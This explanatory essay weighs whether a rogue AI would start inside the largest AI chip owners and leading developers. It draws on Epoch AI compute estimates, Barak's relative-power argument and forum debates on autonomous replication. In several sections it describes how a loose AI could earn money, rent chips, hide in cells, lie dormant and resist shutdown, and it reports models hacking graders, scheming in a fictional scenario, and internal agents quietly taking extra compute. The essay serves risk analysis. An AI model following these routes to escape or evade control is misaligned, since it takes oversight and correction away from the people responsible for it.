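# Whether a rogue AI would most likely arise inside the largest compute holders

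## What the question asks, and who holds the computing power

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its operators did not approve, in ways they do not control. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about where one would begin. Some think it would start with almost no computing power, as a program on stolen or quietly rented machines, facing defenders who hold nearly all the world's AI chips. Others think the first dangerous system would be a new and very capable model running inside the company that trained it, which would have one of the world's largest stocks of chips. Whether the concentration of chips in a few companies protects anyone depends a good deal on which view is right.

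Nearly all the computing power, or compute, that matters here comes from AI chips, processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use for comparison, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Most of the public figures on this subject are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Below, a compute holder is an organisation that owns or has contracted to use a large stock of AI chips.

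Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, in as many copies as the chips allow. Leading developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Internal use is when they put their models to work on their own research and software, often before releasing them to the public. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October.

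### Three meanings of "inside"

The claim that a rogue AI would arise "inside" a large compute holder can be about origin, location or control. It can mean that a leading developer made the system, that the system runs on a large holder's machines, or that it controls those machines against the wishes of the people who own or rent them.

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a leading developer's newest model onto forty H100s in a rented warehouse unit and sets it to work as a trading agent. Some weeks later, the agent begins moving money to accounts the thief doesn't know about. The system originated with a leading developer, but it runs outside any large compute holder and controls only forty chips. If the thief had rented the forty chips from Amazon instead, the agent would be running inside a large holder, but it would still control only about one sixty-thousandth of Amazon's computing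 power, which is equivalent to some 2.5 million H100s.

The two sides disagree only mildly about who would train the model. Someone who expects a rogue AI to start small can accept that a leading developer trained it, because it could later be stolen. The two sides disagree more about where the system is running when it first goes wrong, and how much control it could gain from there. Location is easier to study, because there are now reasonable public estimates of who owns the chips and who uses them.

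### Who owns the chips

Chips differ widely in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because real performance varies with the job.

The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the American companies known as hyperscalers for the size of their data-centre fleets, own most of it. Epoch AI calculates that the five held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the world total, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*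 (2026). The other hyperscalers' holdings below are Epoch's figures as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), and those for CoreWeave and SpaceXAI come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The shares are each company's holdings divided by the 20 million total.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
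| Google | about 5 | about 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | about 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | about 12% |
| Meta | about 2.25 | about 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | about 5% |
| Chinese companies together, without smuggled chips | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | about 0.85 | about 4% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | about 0.55 | about 3% |

Dozens of smaller cloud companies, national projects outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla hold the remaining sixth or so. Epoch has no full breakdown of this share.

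Epoch bases these estimates on indirect evidence. It starts from the revenue that chip sellers report, uses average prices to estimate the number of chips sold, and then divides the chips among buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because each company keeps what it designs. Nvidia's are harder because the company discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in roughly half of its data-centre revenue, but not who bought what. Epoch therefore relies on outside analysts, who attributed about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google. It checks these shares against the capital spending that the companies report.

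Epoch also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, a hyperscaler gets (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price would imply. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, it gets 3% to 6% more chips. Epoch then runs the calculation many times with varied inputs and reports the median with a 90% interval.

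The median estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, but the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million, which by itself would move Google's share of the world total between roughly 22% and 27%. The order of the hyperscalers below Google and Microsoft is less certain. One set of analysts put Google slightly ahead of Amazon as a buyer of Nvidia chips in August 2024 and Amazon clearly ahead five months later, and Epoch found only one outside estimate of Oracle's 2024 purchases. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch removed a double count that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, so shares calculated from the older total are slightly too low. The main finding still holds, because the estimates would have to be wrong by some 4 million H100-equivalents, all in the same direction, to bring the five below half of the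 world's compute.

The largest known gap in the ownership table is in China's share. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including the median estimate would raise China's share to between 8% and 10%. The smuggled chips also matter to the argument about rogue AI because no seller or regulator fully knows where this advanced hardware is.

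All of these numbers are also about a year old. Shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is half of Google's entire TPU stock at the end of 2025. The computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the absolute figures in the table are far too low for December 2026. The shares have probably changed much less, since the five hyperscalers took nearly two years to gain eight percentage points.

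### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent developers, do not appear in the table because they rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. A count by user looks quite different. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover research, training and running models for customers.

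| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceXAI |

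The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chips take weeks or months to install, and Epoch's rough guess is that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025. If 16 million were operating, the five developers used about 38% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch tentatively concludes that they used less than half.

Even a company that both owns the chips and trains frontier models uses much of its computing power for other things. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and search, advertising and recommendation systems use much of the rest. By the median estimates, Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's frontier models, used the equivalent of about a third of the company's total computing power. Meta's advertising and content-ranking systems, which are themselves large AI models,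 used about half of the company's AI chips according to outside estimates in mid-2025, though Meta has since shifted towards frontier work. Meta now also has contracts to rent computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Some large owners, by contrast, have no leading developer of their own. Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon have internal labs, but Epoch judges them much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. Together these three companies own about 35% of the world's AI compute, and the most capable models running on their machines mostly belong to other developers.

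AI developers use several large sites that other companies own. Amazon owns the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, and Epoch AI put its capacity at about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Oracle owns the site at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI works, which had reached about 510,000 by May. Microsoft shares its Atlanta site with OpenAI. The most complicated case is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch described in November 2026 as the largest AI data centre in the world. SpaceXAI owns it jointly with outside investors, and Epoch lists its users as SpaceXAI, the coding-software company Cursor, and Anthropic, a leading developer that competes directly with SpaceXAI.

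In such an arrangement, the owner typically runs the building, power and hardware, while the tenant chooses which models to load and is best placed to notice if one misbehaves. If an Anthropic model went rogue at New Carlisle, it would be equally fair to say that this happened inside Amazon or inside Anthropic. Whether a rogue AI would arise inside the largest compute holders therefore depends partly on whether tenants count as holders. The main owners are Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but OpenAI and Anthropic also belong near the top of the list if tenants count. Counting them is more useful, because the tenant's model is the one that might go wrong.

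The companies that rent computing power are quickly renting more. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes contracts with SpaceX, Google and others. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report on the same deals, puts their combined power at 14.8 gigawatts, arriving over the coming years. An internal OpenAI memo had put Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes one of the contracts, a six-year, $45 billion agreement for 460 megawatts at a campus of the cloud company Nscale. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

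There are some signs of a move towards ownership. Epoch noted in early 2026 that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright, and *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company was acquiring its own power-generation equipment. But as of September, Epoch found that OpenAI and Anthropic still owned very little of the hardware they used.

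Epoch illustrates where this could lead by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year, while the world's stock triples. Their share would then grow by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 0.20 × (4/3)⁵, or a little over 80%, after five. Epoch calls this naive, and chip production and what investors can pay for would eventually limit growth at that pace. But their share will probably keep rising for the next year or two, so an AI that runs on a large compute holder's machines is increasingly likely to be running at a leading developer.

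### From training to release

A model passes through several stages, and they do not all use the same organisation's machines.

Training an AI model involves many experiments before the final training run. Epoch estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final runs. Developers do all of this work on chips they own or rent. Even a company with its own data centres may use another company's chips. xAI, for example, trained its Grok 2 model on chips belonging to Oracle.

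Testing overlaps with training because developers evaluate partly trained versions of the model. They load a version onto part of the same fleet, measure what it can do and look for dangerous behaviour. Staff may start using the model for real work, such as writing code or running experiments, before the tests are finished. The model may therefore have access to the company's own systems well before any customer can use it.

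Public figures do not show how much compute goes to internal use. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the other half for inference (running finished models) for its products. An AI agent that writes code for OpenAI's researchers could reasonably be counted in either category.

At public release, the model starts to spread to other organisations' machines. The developer still serves it from its own rented or owned fleet, but cloud companies may also sell access to it from theirs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that Amazon and Microsoft now each sell both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude, while Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini. OpenAI's own capacity figures presumably leave out the machines on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI calls it debatable whether that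 compute should count as OpenAI's, since OpenAI doesn't have operational control over it. Including such cloud-hosted compute would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound, and roughly 25% to Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that since April 2026 OpenAI has no longer received a share of the revenue from the models that Microsoft hosts.

Before release, a closed model normally runs only on machines that its developer owns or rents, unless somebody has stolen the weights. After release, it runs on several large companies' machines, and the developer can directly monitor only some of those machines. Once an open-weight model's files are public, the developer has no list of who is running it or on what hardware, and cannot recall the copies.

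## The case that it would start small and outside

The more hopeful view does not depend on AI systems behaving well. Its supporters can grant that some models will go wrong, including very capable ones, and still expect the lawful owners of the world's chips to come out on top. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Many people and organisations can run a capable model on their own or rented machines.
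2. Hardly anyone watches most of those machines.
3. Leading developers do watch theirs, so a model is more likely to go wrong unnoticed somewhere else.
4. A system on stolen or quietly rented machines can get only a little compute.
5. Defenders have far more compute, and AI at least as good, so they can contain it.

The claims about access and oversight have good support. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and the hardware to run them is easy to get. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help, wrote in a 2024 forum discussion that he could buy or rent AI chips in many places with almost no identity checks. Another forum user had rented 24 H100s the week before without any. One participant in the discussion knew of no law anywhere that forbids an AI from operating on its own behalf, as long as it obeys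 other laws.

It is harder to say whether developers watch their own machines well enough. A developer has security staff, logs of what its agents do, and a very expensive secret to protect, while someone running an open-weight model on a rented server may have none of these. The limits of current models also make it more likely that developers' monitoring is good enough. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary, and an agent that is bad at hiding will last longer where nobody is looking. But developers give their models more access to valuable systems than most outsiders could, so a lapse in their monitoring would do more harm.

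A rogue AI would need an extraordinary theft or fraud to get 10,000 H100s, and those would be only one two-thousandth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using about 174 times as much compute as those chips provide. If the world's stock triples each year, as Epoch AI assumed in its projection, the rogue AI would have to triple its holdings every year to keep the same share.

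### Barak's argument from relative power

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the clearest defence of the last premise, that defenders with more compute can contain a rogue. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argued that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human abilities and does not comply with its makers' specifications. He compares it to North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs by the estimate he cites. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person, because other countries are so much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

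Barak measures intelligence, very roughly, in units of compute. Some compute goes to attackers, some to defenders, and the rest to neutral, profit-driven work. Suppose attackers have *A* units, each producing *a* of harm, and defenders have *D* units, each producing *d* of protection. Defenders stay ahead when *dD* is greater than *aA*, or equivalently when *D*/*A* is greater than *a*/*d*. Barak accepts that nobody knows the safe ratio and that AI could change it. He claims only that it is finite, so defenders with a large enough lead in compute will stay ahead.

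He gives two reasons to expect that the ratio will not be hopeless. First, very large attacks may require disproportionately more resources, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Second, in many successful surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, better intelligence would have helped the defender most. A commenter on the essay doubted the first reason. Terrorists may gain little from killing more people at once, in which case the rarity of huge attacks is weak evidence that they are difficult.

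The argument makes the strong assumption that lawful holders would use enough of their chips for defence. If they put in 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have 200,000 against a rogue with 10,000, a lead of twenty to one. If they put in 0.05%, the two sides would be level, even though lawful holders still owned nearly every chip. Barak recognises this problem and asks that a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute always go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. Without that, the defenders' advantage depends on how quickly companies can move chips from advertising and chatbots to defence in an emergency.

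Barak also assumes that many actors have superintelligent AI and that most of it does what its operators want. He accepts that a superintelligence trying to wipe people out would succeed if there were no others to oppose it. Where there are many, he expects the aligned ones to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare. He therefore rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some level of technology devastates civilisation by default. Barak thinks Bostrom underrated governments' ability to act, and cites how fast they imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

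### When more compute is not enough

Commenters' main objection was that defenders have to succeed many times. One commenter expected superintelligent AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years, producing a series of very lethal inventions. Defenders would need to counter each one in time. If they had an independent 95% chance of handling each of ten such technologies, they would have only about a 60% chance of handling all ten. The chances are probably not independent, because good institutions and monitoring help against several threats at once, so the true odds could be better.

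Barak replied that this seemed to treat the attacker's advantage as infinite. He said he was arguing only that people could keep unaligned systems at bay if those systems were completely dominated, as North Korea is by the United States, and was not promising safety. The commenter answered that a defence can require finite resources and still be out of reach. Stopping an asteroid is possible in principle, for example, but nobody could have done it in 1825. In the notation above, this adds a second condition, which is that *D* must exceed some minimum for each dangerous technology, however small *A* is.

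In that form, the objection is good, and it applies wherever the rogue begins. It matters most if attacks come to require few resources. A small rogue would be unlikely to invent a new weapon before the defenders did, but it might be able to use one that somebody else had invented. The commenters' main example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. They disagreed about whether anyone could build them and whether defenders could cope if someone did. One commenter who took the threat seriously still thought people might win a war against a rogue AI, even one much more capable than humans. The outcome would depend heavily on which AIs the defenders could use, since their own might also be misaligned.

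### How a loose model would grow

The case for a small start also needs an explanation of why the rogue AI would stay small. Much of the debate about this uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). ARA covers a model's abilities to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems in the wild. In 2024 METR described a similar threat model, called rogue replication, in which a model gets loose, earns money, obtains compute, multiplies and avoids shutdown.

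Earning money makes growth possible. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, supposed that a chip rents for $1 an hour. An AI that reliably earns more than that per chip can rent more chips, run more copies and earn more, so the number of copies grows exponentially until something stops it. Segerie expected the population to level off eventually, but feared that by then it would be like an endemic virus.

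Wijk roughly estimated that a very large model, with about ten trillion parameters, could process around 15,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second if it were spread over twenty servers with eight H100s each, linked by an ordinary data-centre network connection. At Segerie's price, those 160 chips would cost $160 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year. If each working agent needed 50 tokens a second, the servers could support 300 agents, and each would have to earn only 53 cents an hour to break even. If chips cost three times as much, each agent would need to earn $1.60 an hour.

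That is very little for a model that can do skilled work, but it leaves out competition. One forum participant pointed out that ordinary companies would run similar agents for profit and push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of the compute. A rogue AI has to pay for staying hidden as well as for its chips, so it would lose money in an honest market. It could make more money by turning to crime or stealing the compute, but both attract more attention.

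*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* estimates a rogue's wealth from what investors would have paid to create it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The argument draws on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, investors would already have paid half as much, six months earlier, for one that was merely hugely profitable. Such competition might allow a threefold return on a training run, but not a thirtyfold one. By that logic, a model that cost $1 billion to train might be worth $3 billion. A rogue copy would be worth less, because the original developer would still be selling the same abilities. The rogue would be as rich as a fairly large company, able to rent a lot of chips but nowhere near able to outspend Google.

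The estimated number of copies depends on the model's size. The *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, puts the limit at a few million instances because its model, roughly human-level at many tasks, is so large. With the hardware in Wijk's example, three million agents would need about 1.6 million H100s, or 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A smaller model would need fewer, but a rogue population in the millions would probably still need an amount of hardware that only the largest companies have.

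Avoiding shutdown gets harder as the rogue grows. Wijk thought that dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, might survive a serious effort to find them, as insurgent groups and hacker networks often have. Segerie added that a rogue could lie dormant on ordinary computers and spread again from a single surviving copy. But a dormant copy earns nothing and controls almost nothing, while an operation that spends millions of dollars on compute has suppliers, bank accounts and electricity bills that investigators can trace.

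### The 2024 argument over autonomous replication

Segerie put the probability at 60% that an AI able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of human control, with natural selection favouring the copies best at preserving themselves. One participant in the discussion found the whole threat model unconvincing for AIs at or slightly above human level. The participant expected such agents to live at the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading countermeasures. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers improved their models, with far fewer chips. The participant compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far worse.

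Wijk, who defended the persistence of rogue AIs in the exchange, also expected them to stay small. He thought rogue AIs of about human ability might be hard to eliminate completely, even if the world tried. But he expressly declined to claim that they could get 5% or more of all GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia makes), or enough to rival a well-resourced lawful actor. Five per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been about a million H100-equivalents, close to what Anthropic was using. Wijk expected the world to shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments handled new chips with more care.

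Another participant thought that a rogue AI might get more compute than the leading developers if it was good enough at hacking. That would be hard from outside, because most computers on the internet are of little use for running a large model, and hyperscalers own most of the suitable chips. To get that much compute, the AI would have to break into the large compute holders, and from then on it would be an inside threat.

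The exchange also exposed a gap in the argument for a small start. Wijk had suggested that tests showing an AI could not evade shutdown would be fairly strong evidence that it could not pose a threat. Another participant objected that developers might give AIs enormous internal access, with minimal controls by default, so a model could do serious harm even if it could not survive outside the developer's systems. The participant added that the risk did not seem especially bad. Wijk agreed that his claim had been too broad. He had meant it to cover only rogue agents operating independently.

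The participants also disagreed about whether a pause by the leading developers would give a rogue AI time to catch up. The sceptic answered that a world able to coordinate a pause could also keep compute from rogue agents. Another participant accepted part of this, but guessed that a serious attempt to slow down might still be 20% less likely to work if there were powerful AIs in the wild. The sceptic's answer is more convincing for new chips than for those already scattered around the world. For example, a pause would not reveal the location of chips smuggled into China.

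Some of this is now out of date. In 2024, Segerie reported that GPT-4, with simple supporting software, could do only a few of the dozen or so tasks that METR used as signs of ARA, and not reliably. Wijk wrote that he would bet heavily on an average person to make more money than a GPT-4 agent. By June 2026, METR reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, sometimes doing work that would take a person weeks. Earning money no longer looks like much of an obstacle, but according to the same report, stealth still does. Researchers have also begun to measure the separate skills needed for autonomous replication, as in *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute.

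METR has shifted some of its attention to risks inside AI companies. In 2026 Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led its report on rogue deployments there, which METR defines as agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, summarising the report, attributed the motive to training that rewards models for solving problems by any means available.

### Release and theft

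An AI wouldn't have to escape if a person deliberately set it loose, a route that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned about. Someone tried a crude version in 2023, using OpenAI's models to build an agent called ChaosGPT and giving it the goal of destroying humanity, which was far beyond its abilities. An AI that pursues a destructive goal on its operator's instructions becomes rogue only once it pursues aims of its own or the operator can no longer control it.

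This route strongly supports the idea of an outside start, because it needs only an open-weight model, some chips and one person with bad intentions or poor judgement. A human accomplice also makes some things easier for the rogue AI by opening bank accounts, signing leases and passing identity checks. The accomplice need not be malicious. One forum participant described a company that sells AI services, lets its agents learn from whatever makes money, and then has them rent their own servers because setting them up is a nuisance. Each step is ordinary business, and the managers could lose control without deciding to release anything. In either case, the AI starts with whatever compute its backer can afford, which for most people is very little.

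Theft could put a more capable model outside its developer. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* notes that the culprit behind a rogue deployment might be the AI itself, an insider at the developer, an external hacker, or several of these together. The thief gets the weights but not the developer's chips, so whether a stolen model stays small depends on who steals it. A criminal group would start from something like Wijk's 160 H100s. A state might instead run the model on a national stock of hundreds of thousands of chips, in which case it would be outside its developer and still have a great deal of compute.

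*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a way for agents to spread without copying model weights. Weight files are very large and hard for current models to copy out, but an agent's character and instructions take up little space. The agent could copy those to a new machine and keep using a model hosted by someone else. It would look small and scattered, although much of its thinking might happen on the servers of a leading developer or a large cloud company. That company could cut it off if it could tell the agent apart from a paying customer.

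### If the first rogue is a frontier model

The premises are most plausible for open-weight models. Anyone can run them, few people monitor them, and defenders have models a few months more advanced. But only the developer can run a new frontier model before its release. Outsiders can get a comparable open-weight model later, but by then the leading developers will probably have more capable ones. The first system at any new level of capability can therefore start outside only if somebody steals it or it copies itself out.

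If developers guard their systems well, trouble is more likely to start elsewhere, but a frontier model can get elsewhere only if those safeguards fail. A supporter could reply that one failure is enough, and that keeping out hackers is a different job from supervising a model at work. That seems right, but the case for an outside start then depends on a specific kind of security failure, in which the weights get out while the copies inside remain under control.

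If someone steals a model, the premise that a rogue AI would have much less compute than its opponents still holds in most cases. A thief with a few hundred chips would face a developer with about a million, running the same model or a better one. The premise fails if the developer's own copies go rogue, because they already run on one of the largest stocks of chips in the world.

The premise about defenders is doubtful either way, because the developer's copies have the same weights as the rogue. One of Barak's commenters argued that AIs are far more alike than people are, and that a flaw in training could make all the copies misaligned for the same reason. Another replied that this applies within a company more than between companies, since different firms' models will have different values. If so, other companies could still defend against the rogue when its developer could not trust its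 own model. If that developer were Anthropic, for example, the defenders could include the other four developers in Epoch's count, which together were using about 4.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly four times Anthropic's total. But they would have to learn of the problem in time and agree to use those chips against it.

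## The case that it would start inside a leading developer

The argument that a rogue AI would start inside a leading developer begins with a new frontier model that only its developer can run, which is the hardest case for the view that it would start outside. An AI has to be very capable to threaten the world, and the first systems that capable will come from the companies with the largest clusters of chips. Training may leave such a system with aims that nobody intended. Its developer will put it to work before anyone else can use it, and will give it source code, passwords and chips for that work. So if the system goes badly wrong, it will probably happen inside the company.

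Somebody could accept most of this and still expect a rogue AI to start elsewhere, because each step can fail in its own way.

### Capability and the largest clusters

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, of the safety research group Redwood Research, argued in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* that to cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to take either a few actions far beyond human ability or a very large number of less remarkable ones. A weak system probably couldn't do either.

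This would be wrong if there were an easy route to mass harm, as Barak's commenters feared with mirror bacteria. A mediocre model could then be dangerous, and many such models run outside the leading developers. Shlegeris knew of no compelling reason to think AIs would be so much better at causing catastrophes than at other work. The best reason he had heard was that a model might sabotage the training of its successors in a few actions, which would be easiest at a developer.

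Capability is fairly strongly linked to large clusters. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its records, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI gives the H100's rated speed as just under 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If chips reached 30% of that in practice, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would take 100 days on about 250,000 H100s, or about seven years on 10,000.

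A leading developer will very likely be first to any new level of capability, but others will follow. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The cost of a given level of performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Followers save on research too. According to Epoch AI, a competitor who learned what had worked could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost.

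The argument that a rogue AI would start inside a leading developer is strongest if the fault comes from how everyone trains frontier models, because the first model capable enough to be dangerous would then probably have it. If models go rogue only occasionally, later models matter too. Suppose each model at some dangerous level has a 1% chance of going rogue, independently of the others. The first would probably not go rogue, but there would be an 87% chance of at least one rogue among 200 models, some of which would belong to smaller companies.

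### Where the bad aims would come from

Developers cannot write a model's aims directly, so they reward behaviour in training and hope that the right aims follow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this might fail at OpenBrain, a fictional leading developer. This scenario is separate from the rogue replication story described earlier.

Most of OpenBrain's training rewards its models for finishing difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. A model that gathers information, collects resources and impresses its supervisors tends to score well. At first it does these things to be helpful. But reasoning from that purpose each time uses compute and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes this step,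 and the model ends up pursuing information and resources for their own sake. By September 2027 the newest model, Agent-4, has aims that conflict with OpenBrain's and is secretly working against the company, which researchers call scheming.

Sceptics are largely right that these arguments assume scheming without showing that it would occur. *AI 2027* describes its account as a best guess and says that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have.

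There is better evidence for milder misbehavior. *AI 2027* cites a case in which OpenAI researchers found models cheating the grading system during a frontier training run, partly because the words "let's hack" appeared in the models' written reasoning. Wiblin explains that such a habit could lead to a rogue deployment because a model usually has limited compute for each task, so one that has learned to finish tasks by any available means has a reason to take more. He considers this the main motive models could have had for a rogue deployment in mid-2026. Developers find the cheating hard to train away because every cheat that fools the graders earns a reward.

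METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), led by Wijk and Cotra, assessed the means, motive and opportunity of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. An agent that quietly takes extra chips to finish a coding job is out of its operators' control, but it is not trying to take over the world. The idea that such agents would form hidden long-term plans is still mostly conjecture.

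Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests another way for a model to take that step. The model could finish training with largely benign aims and develop dangerous ones while in use. The author thinks this is the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AIs. If so, the hostility could begin wherever many copies are running. Before release, that means at the developer, but afterwards it could be almost anywhere.

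Doubts about scheming weaken the case that a rogue AI would start inside a leading developer more than the case that it would start outside one. It could start outside even if training didn't go wrong, because a person could set a model loose deliberately.

### Early use and privileged access

The argument that a rogue AI would arise inside a leading developer holds only if the developer uses a new model for real work before release and the model starts to misbehave during that period. A model that merely cheats to finish its tasks has no reason to wait, and would probably misbehave as soon as the tasks got hard enough.

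A scheming model might well wait to act. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it has a real chance of winning. By the time the AIs acted, companies might have spread them through the whole economy, and the rebellion would then have no single place of origin.

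A model inside a developer would at least have extensive access. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of METR's findings, describes internal agents working autonomously, with broad permissions, on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models. Shlegeris thought the danger depended on how much access the agents needed for their work, and that it would probably be serious if they did a lot of research with direct access to model weights. Developers could give the agents less access, but that would presumably make them less useful, and a company in a close race may not want to do it.

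METR did not think the agents of early 2026 could take over or keep a rogue deployment going through a serious investigation. But it warned that their means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly within months.

### Rogue deployments, inside and out

Shlegeris, who introduced much of the vocabulary for this debate, defines a rogue deployment as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent. Those measures might include a weaker but trusted model that monitors a stronger one, and security that makes the weights hard to steal.

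Some catastrophes would involve a rogue deployment, in which something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place and lets copies of the model run without them. Those copies would then cause the harm. Other catastrophes would happen with every measure still in place, because the measures were not good enough to detect or stop them.

In an external rogue deployment, the weights leave the developer and run on hardware that it does not control. In an internal one, the copies run in the developer's own data centre. Shlegeris gives examples for each of the three possible culprits mentioned earlier:

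- The model itself might start unauthorised copies on the company's machines, or copy itself to servers elsewhere.
- An employee might run the model for personal gain, spy for a foreign state, or skip the safety steps out of laziness. Shlegeris includes senior executives, who might use a model in a power struggle with colleagues, competitors or governments.
- An outside hacker might steal the weights. A hacker who broke in but could not get them out might run the model where it was and use it from a distance.

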